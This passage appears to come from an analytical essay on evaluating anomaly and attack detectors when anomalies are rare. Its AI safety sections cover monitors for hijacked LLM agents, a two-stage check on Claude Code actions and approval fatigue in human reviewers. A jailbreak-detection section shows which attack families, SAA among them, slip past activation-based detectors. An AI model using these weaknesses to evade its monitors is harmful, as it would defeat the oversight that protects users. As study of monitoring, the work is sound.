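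The natural unit is whatever someone acts on after an alarm, such as a whole session if an analyst reads all of it.

### Precision when attacks are rare

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) use the session as the unit of counting. The agents are language models that use tools such as e-mail and payment services, and an attacker hijacks one by planting instructions in something it reads. A detector scores the record of each finished session, and an alarm sends the session to an analyst. In the eleven earlier evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 percent of the test samples, and none varied that share.

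One of the simple detectors tested on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic sessions, was a logistic regression based on which tools the agent called and on features such as session length. It had an AUROC of 0.879 and, at a threshold fixed on the training data, a TPR of 77.1 percent and an FPR of 19.2 percent. About half of the test sessions were attacks, so precision on the test set works out to 80 percent. At a base rate of 2 percent, precision is 7.6 percent, and the analyst would receive 203 of every 1,000 sessions, of which 15 would be hijacked. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, precision falls to 0.4 percent.

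Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that asks a language model whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request. They ran it on AgentDojo, a collection of recorded agent sessions, with two different language models and the decision rule that comes with the monitor:

| Detector | Test data | AUROC | TPR | FPR | Precision at 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
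| Logistic regression | AgentDrift | 0.879 | 77% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Recurrent neural network | AgentDrift | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | AgentDojo | 0.930 | 90% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 0.934 | 88% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

The two versions of AlignmentCheck have almost the same AUROC and TPR, but one has more than three times the precision of the other. The 32 percent figure is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 20 to 59 percent. It also does not hold on AgentDrift, where the same version flagged 31 percent of the harmless sessions and had a precision of 5.4 percent at a 2 percent base rate.

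The kind of normal input matters too. AgentDrift includes hard negatives, which are normal inputs that resemble anomalies. The logistic regression flagged 11.8 percent of the ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7 percent of the hard negatives. If a share h of normal inputs are hard negatives, the overall FPR is a weighted average:

FPR = (1 − h) × 11.8% + h × 38.7%

In the test set h was 27 percent, which gives the 19.2 percent in the table. At a 2 percent base rate, precision would have been 11.7 percent with only ordinary sessions and 3.9 percent with only hard negatives. Changing from all ordinary sessions to all hard negatives lowers precision as much as reducing the base rate from 2 percent to about 0.6 percent. A precision figure therefore needs a description of the normal inputs as well as a base rate, and an evaluator can raise the figure by leaving out the difficult inputs.

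### Carrying precision from one dataset to another

The weighted average above comes from a benchmark, where the evaluator knows which inputs are anomalies. In use, nobody knows which alarms are false without checking them. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, found a case where an official record made checking possible. Their detector scanned the price of stock-index futures for sudden moves, which it took as signs of an economic announcement. They ran it on three sets of candidate dates and compared the results with the official announcement calendars:

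| Candidate dates | Number | Base rate | Alarms | Real | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 140 | 100% | 126 | 126 | 100% |
| First Fridays (jobs reports) | 200 | 82% | 122 | 111 | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 (inflation reports) | 1,569 | 10.5% | 596 | 109 | 18.3% |

The detector's average precision on the first two sets was 95.5 percent. Using that figure to predict the result on the third set gives a value 422 percent too high. Bayes' rule gives 17.7 percent, which is 3.3 percent below the measured value.

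A programming mistake gave the detector an FPR of 36 percent. The code compared price moves over two minutes with the typical variation over one second, so about a third of ordinary periods looked extreme. The Federal Reserve dates could not have exposed the mistake, because every date had a real announcement, so there were no normal inputs to flag. More generally, when nearly all inputs in a test are anomalies, precision is near 100 percent whatever the FPR.

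The 3.3 percent error is less impressive as a forecast because Huang and colleagues used the third set's own base rate and TPR, which an operator would not know in advance. They argue that the TPR and FPR carry over between datasets even though precision does not, but the counts in the table imply a TPR of 90 percent for the Federal Reserve dates and about 66 percent for the inflation reports. With the TPR from the Federal Reserve dates, Bayes' rule would have predicted a precision of about 23 percent, which is off by about a quarter but still far closer to the actual precision than 95.5 percent.

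### When the base rate is unknown

Most operators do not know their base rate, and the simplest response is to calculate precision for a range of values. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, did this for automatic checkers that look for fabricated references in scientific papers. They took 2 percent as a realistic share of fabricated references and repeated the calculation for values from 1 to 5 percent. For three of the language models they tested as checkers, their TPRs and FPRs imply the following precisions:

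| Checker | TPR | FPR | Precision at 1% | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5.0% | 9% | 16% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16.1% | 5% | 10% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70.2% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The checkers rank in the same order in every column because changing the base rate multiplies each checker's ratio of real to false alarms by the same factor. An evaluator can therefore rank detectors by precision without knowing the base rate, but needs it to judge whether any of them is good enough. Precision also does not account for misses, so Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first even though it misses more than half of the fabricated references.

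An operator with a minimum acceptable precision can turn the question round and ask what base rate would be high enough:

π / (1 − π) = [FPR / TPR] × [P / (1 − P)]

A detector with a TPR of 80 percent and an FPR of 1 percent reaches a precision of 10 percent when about 0.14 percent of inputs are anomalies. The operator then only has to judge whether anomalies are more common than about 1 in 700, which may be possible without a precise estimate.

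Once the detector is running, its alarms give some information about the base rate. The share of inputs that raise an alarm, q, is made up of real and false alarms:

q = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR

Solving for π gives

π = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimate, named after the epidemiologists who introduced it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). They needed it because the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who have a disease. Researchers now also use it to correct the grades that language models assign to other models' answers, as in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).

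The estimate works badly for rare anomalies. Take the million inputs with 1,000 anomalies again, and a detector with a TPR of 80 percent and an FPR of 1 percent. It raises 800 real alarms and 9,990 false ones, so q is 1.079 percent. If the operator knows the FPR exactly, the formula returns the correct base rate. Small errors in the FPR spoil it:

| FPR the operator assumes | Estimated base rate |
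|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.23% |
| 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1.1% | −0.03% |

When anomalies are rare, an error in the FPR shifts the estimated base rate by about 1/(TPR − FPR) times that error. If the uncertainty in the FPR exceeds the base rate, an analyst cannot tell a realistic number of anomalies from none. The uncertainty in the estimated base rate also grows as the TPR and FPR get closer together. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out this problem for language models used as graders.

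A well-known survey of coronavirus antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, ran into this trouble in 2020. About 1.5 percent of the people in the sample tested positive. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* gives a TPR of 81.8 percent for the test and an FPR of 0.5 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.2 to 1.2 percent. The Rogan–Gladen formula turns these into very different results:

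| FPR | Estimated share infected | Share of positive tests that were real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.6% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 1.2% | 0.4% | 20% |

The survey's own 95 percent interval for the share infected was 0.7 to 1.8 percent. *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) widened it to between 0.3 and 2.4 percent, mostly to allow for possible variation in the test's error rates between laboratories. Another reanalysis gave 0 to 2.1 percent. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, recommend Bayesian inference for such cases because it carries the uncertainty in the error rates through to the final estimate. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, criticise the ordinary Rogan–Gladen estimate for treating those rates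 as known and for often giving negative values.

Resampling is another way to account for the uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to find pairs of peer reviews that made similar points. The model's FPR was 3.2 percent, based on three errors in 94 pairs. To get an interval for the true share of similar pairs, the researchers repeated the correction 10,000 times, each time with a new sample of papers and new values for the TPR and FPR. They set the estimate to zero whenever the model flagged fewer than 3.2 percent of pairs. Such a zero means that there are too few alarms to measure the base rate, and the true value may well be higher.

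The correction cannot give a useful estimate of the number of faults when a detector raises no alarms. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that monitored an automated transaction agent and flagged nothing in one batch of conversations that contained faults. For batches with some alarms, the paper estimates that the true number of faults was three to six times the number reported. It treats this as a rough illustration, partly because the TPR of about 20 percent was for patterns of faults, while the alarm rate was for single turns of a conversation.

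Two simpler calculations avoid some of these difficulties. For any detector that does better than chance, the FPR on live traffic cannot exceed the overall alarm rate, q. *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test* applied this to mass testing in Slovakia, where it found an upper limit on the test's FPR by taking the counties with the fewest positive results and assuming that every positive was false. The base rate, in turn, cannot exceed q/TPR.

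Checking a random sample of alarms is better still, because it measures precision directly. Suppose the operator in the example checks 500 of the 10,790 alarms and finds that 37 are real, a precision of 7.4 percent. The base rate is then q × precision / TPR = 1.079% × 0.074 / 0.8, or 0.10 percent. This calculation does not use the FPR, but it assumes that the TPR from testing also applies to live anomalies and that the people checking the alarms make few mistakes.

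### A second stage of review

The usual reply to these calculations is that an alarm need not be the final decision. A detector that takes little compute can select inputs for a more careful check. Anomalies are much more common among the selected inputs than in the original traffic, and the base rate for the second check is the precision of the first detector.

Suppose the first stage has a TPR of 95 percent and an FPR of 5 percent. From a million inputs with 1,000 anomalies, it passes on 950 anomalies and 49,950 normal inputs, which raises the base rate from 0.1 to 1.9 percent. A second stage with a TPR of 90 percent and an FPR of 1 percent then keeps 855 anomalies and about 500 normal inputs. The final precision is 63 percent, and the combined FPR is 0.05 percent, far lower than that of either stage alone.

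This assumes that the second stage is just as accurate on inputs the first stage got wrong as on any others. Suppose 0.5 percent of all normal inputs are hard negatives, and the first stage flags them all. The second stage flags half of them but only 0.75 percent of other normal inputs, so its FPR over all normal inputs is still 1 percent. The first stage now passes on 4,995 hard negatives and 44,955 other normal inputs. The second stage flags about 2,500 of the hard negatives and 340 of the others, so precision falls from 63 to 23 percent. Testing each stage separately on normal inputs would give the same FPRs in both cases, so the evaluator has to test the stages together.

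Shared misses have the opposite effect, because an anomaly that both stages would miss is already lost at the first. But a second stage that checks only the first stage's alarms cannot recover anomalies the first stage missed, and it adds misses of its own.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a deployed two-stage system in which a language model checks the riskier actions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, before they run. The model first gives a quick yes or no, then reasons about the actions it flagged. The second stage cut the FPR from 8.5 to 0.4 percent on 10,000 real actions, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6 to 17 percent on 52 real cases. Anthropic does not give a base rate, but if 0.1 percent of actions were dangerous, the second stage would raise precision from 1.1 to 17 percent.

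The two stages use the same model and read the same text apart from a final instruction, so they may well share errors. Anthropic measured the complete system, so its 0.4 percent already includes any shared errors. But it would be wrong to assume that a third stage of the same kind would multiply the ratio of real to false alarms by the same factor again.

Using a different model does not guarantee independent errors either. Abbasi and colleagues report that the Llama and Claude versions of AlignmentCheck agreed on which sessions to flag with a kappa of 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Two accurate monitors will agree fairly often because both are right, but with the TPRs and FPRs measured on AgentDojo, independent errors would give a kappa of only about 0.44. The two versions therefore seem to make many of the same mistakes, perhaps because they share a prompt.

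The first stage can also send the inputs it is unsure about to the second stage. Kim and colleagues built a reference checker that looks up each entry in databases and sends only the uncertain ones to a language model. Adding the language model raised the TPR from 82 to 99 percent and lowered the FPR from 5.1 to 3.7 percent. At a 2 percent base rate, that raises precision from about 25 to 35 percent. They treat these results as an upper limit because they developed the database checker alongside the benchmark.

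### How people respond to mostly false alarms

In many systems the second stage is a person. The Bayes' rule calculation uses a fixed TPR for that person, but people may pay less attention when most alarms turn out to be false. Axelsson found no experiments on this in intrusion detection and relied on research from power stations, paper mills and similar plants. That research suggested that most operators would lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms were false.

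Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports how often people refused a rare dangerous command among harmless ones. Claude Code can ask the user to approve each command before it runs, and nearly all of these commands are harmless. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. In each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

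Anthropic ran the study to support replacing these requests with its automatic check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. The decline during a session could come from tiredness as well as the rarity of dangerous commands. A second group that saw dangerous commands more often would have helped separate the two explanations, but the study did not include one.

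Even so, a tired reviewer may add little. Anthropic reports that ordinary users refuse about 3 percent of all requests, which is a rough guide to the FPR of a human reviewer. Suppose reviewers with this FPR and the 5 percent TPR from late in a session handled the 950 real and 49,950 false alarms from the first stage above. They would confirm about 48 of the real alarms and 1,500 of the false ones. This would raise the precision from 1.9 to only 3.1 percent and lose 95 percent of the anomalies the detector had caught.

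## Measures that show performance at low false-alarm rates

When anomalies are rare, an operator can only use strict thresholds, which lie at the far left of the ROC curve. AUROC gives this region almost no weight because FPRs below 1 percent add at most 0.01 to the area, while FPRs above 50 percent can add up to 0.5. A detector can therefore have a high AUROC yet catch no anomalies at a threshold the operator can use. Most of the alternatives either give more weight to the highest scores or measure performance at strict thresholds directly.

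### AUPRC and the class mix of the test set

The precision-recall curve shows how precision changes as the threshold falls and recall (the TPR) rises. AUPRC is the area under it, and the usual way to calculate it is average precision. For each anomaly, lower the threshold until the detector just flags it, and note the precision at that point. With m anomalies,

average precision = (1/m) × (sum of the precisions at the m anomalies)

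In the earlier example, the normal inputs score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the anomalies score 5, 7, 8 and 9. Precision is 1 with the threshold at 9, 8 or 7, and 4/5 with it at 5, where one of the five alarms is false. The average of these four precisions is 0.95, which happens to equal the AUROC. Replacing each normal input with a hundred copies leaves the AUROC unchanged but lowers the precision at 5 to 4/104 and the average to 0.76.

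A detector that scores inputs at random has a precision equal to the test set's base rate of anomalies at every threshold, so its AUPRC equals that rate too. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) lists common test sets in which anomalies make up from 0.19 to 90 percent of the data. The 90 percent comes from a version of CIFAR-10 that treats one class as normal and the other nine as anomalous, so random scores reach an AUPRC of 0.90 on it.

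For a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 and equal-width bell curves, AUPRC varies with the test set as follows:

| Base rate of the test set | AUPRC by chance | AUPRC of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 17% (one anomaly to five normal inputs) | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.13 |

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend AUPRC for infrequent anomalies because it takes the base rate into account. But their AUPRC figures reflect the base rate of their test sets, which have one anomaly for every five normal inputs. On CIFAR-10, their baseline detector had an average AUROC of 0.893 and an average AUPRC of 0.592. When it caught 95 percent of anomalies, it also flagged 34.9 percent of normal inputs. Those rates give a precision of 35 percent in the test mix but 0.3 percent at a base rate of 0.1 percent, so the AUPRC of 0.592 doesn't show how well the detector would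 do on rare anomalies.

*OOD-RL-Bench* also recommends AUPRC because anomaly labels are often imbalanced, but calculates it on a test set with one normal score for every anomalous one. With this balance, the chance level is about 0.5 and AUPRC adds little to AUROC. The best detector averages 0.851 on AUPRC and 0.874 on AUROC.

AUPRC also depends on which class is treated as positive, even in a balanced test set. One detector simulated by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues has an AUPRC of 0.64 when anomalies are the positive class and 0.93 when normal inputs are.

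### Average precision at a chosen base rate

Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, remove the dependence on the test set by fixing a reference base rate, π₀. If the test set has a base rate of π, they multiply the number of false positives (FP) by a weight and leave the true positives (TP) alone:

calibrated precision = TP / (TP + w·FP), where w = π(1 − π₀) / [π₀(1 − π)]

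This is Bayes' rule for alarms with π₀ as the base rate. Averaging it over the anomalies gives calibrated average precision, which Siblini and colleagues call calibrated AUC-PR. On credit-card transactions of which 0.17 percent were fraudulent, they compared the formula with the older method of discarding inputs at random until the test set had the desired base rate. The average of 1,000 random runs was very close to the formula's result.

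The nine-score test set has a base rate of 4/9. For π₀ = 1 percent, w is 79.2, so each false positive counts as about 79. Precision at the lowest-scoring anomaly becomes 4/(4 + 79.2), or 4.8 percent, and the calibrated average is 0.76. The other three precisions are still 1, because none of the five normal inputs scored above 7. But five inputs are too few to distinguish an FPR of zero from one of 10 percent, and an FPR of 10 percent would reduce precision to about 7 percent at this base rate. Reweighting cannot account for false positives that a small test set missed.

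Siblini and colleagues suggest setting π₀ to the lowest base rate expected in use, so that the result describes the worst case. A fixed π₀ also helps with monitoring. If a fraud detector's AUPRC falls during a month with less fraud, the calibrated version shows whether the detector itself got worse.

The choice of π₀ can change which detector ranks higher. Suppose detector A scores half of the anomalies above every normal input and scores the other half like normal inputs. Detector B scores every anomaly just below the top 2 percent of normal inputs.

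| | AUROC | Average precision at 50% | Average precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Detector B | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.19 |

An average of precision over thresholds, unlike precision at one operating point, can rank detectors differently at different base rates. As the base rate falls, the average comes to depend almost entirely on the anomalies that score higher than nearly all normal inputs. Detector B has no such anomalies. Siblini and colleagues saw a similar effect on four real datasets with fewer than 1 percent positives. When they set π₀ to 50 percent, the calibrated measures ranked models more like AUROC than like the original AUPRC.

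The same correction works for the F1 score. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which studies ways of controlling language models through their activations, defines a calibrated F1 that can be written as

F1 at π₀ = 2·TPR / [2·TPR + FPR·(1 − π₀)/π₀ + (1 − TPR)]

A detector with a TPR of 80 percent and an FPR of 1 percent has an F1 of 0.88 at a base rate of 50 percent and 0.14 at 0.1 percent.

### The dispute over AUPRC

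Many papers prefer AUPRC simply because positives are rare. *VAE-Inf* (2026), for example, states that AUROC can mislead under severe imbalance because the abundant normal samples may dominate it, and that AUPRC is more informative. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024), McDermott, Zhang and colleagues argue that this claim is wrong as a general rule. Using a language model, they searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the claim. Of these, 167 gave no source, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make it.

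Their main theorem puts the two measures in the same form. Set the threshold at the score of a random anomaly, and let q be the share of all inputs that score above it. Then

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − average of (1 − π)·FPR / q

AUROC and AUPRC both average over the anomalies. The share of alarms that are false is (1 − π)·FPR / q, where q is the alarm rate, so AUPRC is one minus the average of this share. A false positive lowers both measures, but it lowers AUPRC more when the threshold is strict, because AUPRC divides by the alarm rate and a strict threshold produces few alarms.

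For example, suppose the highest score belongs to a normal input and the second highest to an anomaly. Swapping them raises precision at that anomaly from 1/2 to 1. Suppose also that the fifth anomaly has 100 normal inputs above it. Swapping it with the normal input directly above it raises precision there from 5/105 to 5/104, a gain of about 0.0005. Each swap corrects the order of one pair, so AUROC rises by the same amount both times, but average precision rises about a thousand times more after the first swap.

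McDermott and colleagues state as a second theorem that correcting a higher-scoring mistake always improves AUPRC more than correcting a lower-scoring one. This has exceptions for average precision on a finite test set. One example is a ranking, from highest score to lowest, of five normal inputs, five anomalies, one normal input and one anomaly. Swapping the inputs at ranks 5 and 6 raises average precision by 0.006, while swapping those at ranks 11 and 12 raises it by 0.008. The theorem is better read as describing a strong tendency, which is enough for the practical argument.

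Because these metrics weight parts of the ranking differently, they can disagree about which detector is better. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a detector that adds a separate confidence output to a CIFAR-10 classifier. Compared with the baseline, it raised the average AUROC from 0.844 to 0.869 and cut FPR95 from 49.3 to 38.7 percent, but AUPRC fell from 0.519 to 0.486. This is probably because the detector fixed many mistakes in the middle of the ranking but put more normal inputs near the top.

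McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when nobody knows how a model will be used, or when misses do serious harm, as in early cancer screening. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are much worse than misses, as in choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

Choosing models by AUPRC can be unfair when two groups have different base rates. The highest scores tend to belong to the group with the higher base rate, so choosing by AUPRC tends to improve results for that group. In a simulation with base rates of 5 and 1 percent, optimising AUPRC helped the 5 percent group much more, and in one version it lowered the other group's AUROC. On four real datasets, the effect was mixed when the groups had similar base rates and clearer when the rates differed more. This is a reason to calculate the measures separately for each population a detector serves.

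Most alarm systems resemble the molecule example, since someone has to deal with every alarm and only the highest scores can raise one. AUPRC is therefore still better than AUROC for choosing between these detectors. Rarity still matters indirectly, because a low base rate forces the operator to use a strict threshold. A first-stage filter, however, must miss very few anomalies, so mistakes at lower scores matter too.

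McDermott and colleagues also dismiss the complaint that AUROC looks misleadingly high when positives are rare, because a comparison between models depends only on which one scores higher. That is fair for comparisons, but an operator deciding whether to deploy a detector needs to know its precision at one threshold. Neither AUROC nor AUPRC gives that figure. AUPRC averages precision over every level of recall, including levels the operator would never choose.

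*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both areas for applications that must cap the share of false alarms. It proposes an area based on the highest recall achievable under such a cap. This area matches the operator's problem more closely, but it still depends on the base rate because it is based on precision.

### TPR at a fixed low FPR

The TPR at one strict FPR, α, is a more direct measure. At an FPR of 1 percent, detector A catches 50.5 percent of anomalies and detector B catches none. The operator can set α based on how many false alarms reviewers can handle, such as Axelsson's limit of 100 a day.

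Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued for this measure in privacy research in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. A membership inference attack tries to work out whether a given example was in a model's training data. Like an anomaly detector, it scores each example and compares the score with a threshold. Training examples are the positive class. Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1 percent of users with certainty and guesses at random on the rest, while the other is right 50.05 percent of the time on everyone. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first seriously threatens anyone's privacy.

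They found the same problem in a real attack, which predicts that an example was in the training data if the model's error on it is low. On a balanced test, the attack was right 60 percent of the time. But among the 1 percent of examples it ranked most likely to be training data, it was right only 48 percent of the time. At an FPR of 0.1 percent, its TPR was 0 percent, and it did no better than chance at any FPR below 20 percent. It succeeded by recognising examples that were not in the training data.

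Carlini and colleagues prefer the TPR and FPR to precision and recall because the base rate is often unknown. However, a TPR at one fixed FPR describes only one point on the ROC curve. A detector can do well at an FPR of 1 percent and badly at 0.1 percent. Detector B, for example, catches nothing at 1 percent but everything at 5 percent. A developer can also try several values of α and report the most flattering result.

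Carlini and colleagues therefore also ask for the full ROC curve, with logarithmic scales on both axes. On a linear axis, FPRs below 0.1 percent take up a thousandth of the width. On a logarithmic axis, the range from 0.01 to 0.1 percent is as wide as the range from 10 to 100 percent.

A log-log ROC plot also makes precision easy to read. For a given base rate, points with the same ratio of TPR to FPR have the same precision, and they lie on a line parallel to the diagonal for random alarms. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, 50 percent precision requires a ratio of 999, so its line is almost exactly three factors of ten above that diagonal. The vertical axis squeezes TPRs of 90 and 99 percent close together, so a table of TPRs at a few fixed FPRs is a useful addition. The plot also cannot show an FPR of zero.

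There has since been a call for the same plots and tables in AI alignment work, for detectors of deceptive behavior in language models. Some of these detectors have AUROCs between 0.97 and 0.99, and the differences between them only become clear at low FPRs.

### Partial AUROC

Partial AUROC summarises the left end of the curve instead of a single point. Dividing the area up to a maximum FPR of α by α gives the average TPR over that range:

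partial AUROC = (1/α) × (area under the ROC curve from FPR 0 to α)

A perfect detector scores 1, and random alarms score α/2. With α = 1 percent, detector A scores 0.50 and detector B scores 0. *LeakBoost* (2026), another study of membership inference, uses partial AUROC and the TPR at low FPRs as its main measures and treats the full AUROC as supplementary. It argues that an average over the low-FPR range is more stable and informative.

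Partial AUROC still gives most of its weight to the upper end of its FPR range. When α is 1 percent, nine tenths of the weight falls on FPRs between 0.1 and 1 percent, so the result is of little use to an operator who can tolerate only 0.01 percent. Programs also scale the area differently. Some don't divide it by α, so the maximum is α, and others rescale it so that random alarms get 0.5. A report has to state both α and the scaling, because a partial AUROC of 0.5 can mean an average detection rate of 50 percent if the area is divided by α, or performance no better than chance if it is rescaled.

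### AUTC and the separation of scores

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues had a different concern. Two detectors can both rank every anomaly above every normal input, yet one may leave a wide gap between the classes and the other almost none. A small error in the threshold does no harm to the first but could ruin the second. Their measure, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), is meant to capture this difference. It requires scores between 0 and 1. They plot the FPR and the share of anomalies missed against the threshold, and average the areas under the two curves:

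AUTC = (area under the FPR curve + area under the miss curve) / 2

A lower AUTC is better. A perfect detector that scores all normal inputs 0 and all anomalies 1 has an AUTC of 0, and an uninformative one has an AUTC of 0.5. Two simulated detectors both have an AUROC of 1, but their AUTCs are 0.05 and 0.43 because only the first separates the scores of the two classes widely.

The formula has a simpler equivalent. The area under the FPR curve equals the mean score of the normal inputs, and the area under the miss curve equals one minus the mean score of the anomalies. So

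AUTC = [1 − (mean anomaly score − mean normal score)] / 2

AUTC thus depends only on the two means. It contains no specific information about the few normal inputs with the highest scores, which determine where a strict threshold has to be. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' own results show the consequence. They compared ODIN with SNGP, a detector that replaces the network's last layer with a statistical model, using CIFAR-10 as normal data and Tiny ImageNet as anomalies:

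| Detector | AUROC | AUTC | Anomalies missed at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 0.991 | 0.336 | 4.3% |
| SNGP | 0.974 | 0.264 | 14.1% |

SNGP has the better AUTC but misses three times as many anomalies.

A more basic objection is that rescaling the scores changes AUTC without changing the detector. Suppose all normal inputs score 0.4 and all anomalies 0.5, which gives an AUTC of 0.45. A steep S-shaped curve centred on 0.45 can move these scores to 0.007 and 0.993. The detector raises the same alarms at an equivalent threshold, but its AUTC falls to 0.007. A Mahalanobis distance has no upper limit, so the evaluator has to choose a way to map it to the range 0 to 1 before calculating AUTC. Dividing by the largest distance in the test set can let a single extreme input push all the other scores towards 0.

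Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC is sensitive to rescaling and weights misses and false alarms equally. They recommend reporting it alongside the error rates at a fixed threshold. The plot from which AUTC is computed may be more useful than AUTC itself, because it shows how quickly the error rates change around the threshold in use.

### Detection rates for separate kinds of attack

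Tehabsim and colleagues show how far AUROC and low-FPR performance can diverge in practice. They tested detectors that read a language model's internal activity for signs of a jailbreak, using four chat models and twelve families of attack. Their main example, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmless and malicious prompts. With a threshold set on real users' prompts for an FPR of 5 percent, it gave these results for six of the families on Llama-2:

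| Attack family | AUROC | TPR at a 5% FPR budget |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 0.969 | 93.6% |
| TAP | 0.944 | 80.0% |
| SAA | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| PAIR | 0.936 | 76.8% |
| DrAttack | 0.922 | 58.4% |
| Zulu | 0.902 | 3.4% |

SAA has a slightly higher AUROC than PAIR, but the detector catches about one SAA prompt in nine and three PAIR prompts in four. The bell-curve model predicts a TPR of about 72 percent for SAA. The measured TPR is far lower because the SAA prompts have nearly identical scores, much like the anomalies of detector B. When the measured FPR rises from 5.4 to 7.6 percent, the TPR for SAA jumps from 11.4 to 100 percent.

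The 11.4 percent is therefore fragile, and a slightly different calibration set could have produced a very different figure. A different figure would not make the detector dependable, since the operator cannot know in advance which side of the threshold such a cluster will fall on. On Llama-3, by contrast, the TPR for SAA was 0.2 percent, which Tehabsim and colleagues describe as a stable miss. Plotting each family's TPR against the FPR distinguishes the fragile result from the stable miss, which a single number cannot do.

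Allowing fewer false alarms changes the ranking of the detectors. The table gives averages over the twelve families for MTK and two simpler methods, a linear probe and windowed perplexity. The linear probe is a logistic regression on the model's activations. Windowed perplexity measures how improbable the prompt's text is, without using the activations.

| Model | Detector | Mean AUROC | Mean TPR at a 5% budget | Mean TPR at a 1% budget |
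|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | MTK | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-2 | Linear probe | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-2 | Windowed perplexity | 0.574 | 25.2% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3 | MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Llama-3 | Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |

On Llama-3, MTK has a higher AUROC than the probe and catches more attacks at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, but at 1 percent it catches less than half as many as the probe. On Llama-2, windowed perplexity has an AUROC not far above chance but still beats MTK at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. Windowed perplexity resembles detector A because it catches every SAA prompt and few of the other attacks.

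The probe's average TPR of 41.6 percent is the highest of any internal detector at the 1 percent budget, but it caught none of the SAA prompts. If 0.1 percent of prompts were attacks, a TPR of 41.6 percent and an FPR of 1 percent would give a precision of 4 percent. At the 5 percent budget, 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model had a TPR below 20 percent on at least one family of 50 or more prompts, despite an AUROC of at least 0.85 on that family.

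AUROC is still useful for finding out why a detector misses a family of attacks. HiddenDetect, another internal detector, had an AUROC of 0.09 for SAA on Llama-3, so it ranked most of these attacks below harmless prompts. No reasonable threshold would fix this, and the score has to change. MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for the same attacks. It ranked them above most harmless prompts but below the few highest-scoring ones that determine a strict threshold, so a looser threshold would catch them but also cause more false alarms.

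### When a low base rate changes the preferred detector

Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, tested a system that combines five scores from three detectors of AI-generated images. They compared it with AIDE-PROGAN, the best of the five on its own, on 1,000 photographs of real faces and 1,000 generated ones. Both used a threshold of 0.5, and generated images were the positive class:

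| | Accuracy | TPR | FPR | Precision at 50% base rate | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined system | 94.7% | 96.0% | 6.6% | 93.6% | 12.8% |
| AIDE-PROGAN alone | 94.7% | 90.1% | 0.7% | 99.2% | 56.5% |

The combined system and AIDE-PROGAN have identical accuracy, and someone who mainly wants to catch generated images might choose the combined system for its higher TPR. In a stream of 100,000 images with 1,000 generated ones, it would catch 59 more generated images than AIDE-PROGAN but raise about 5,800 more false alarms, or roughly 99 for each additional image caught.

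AIDE-PROGAN also had the higher AUROC in this comparison, at 0.996 against 0.990. Singh and colleagues then refitted the combined system on the same kind of faces. The refitted version had an AUROC of 0.9985 and an accuracy of 98.1 percent, both higher than AIDE-PROGAN's. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, however, its precision would be 4.7 percent, compared with 11.4 percent for AIDE-PROGAN.

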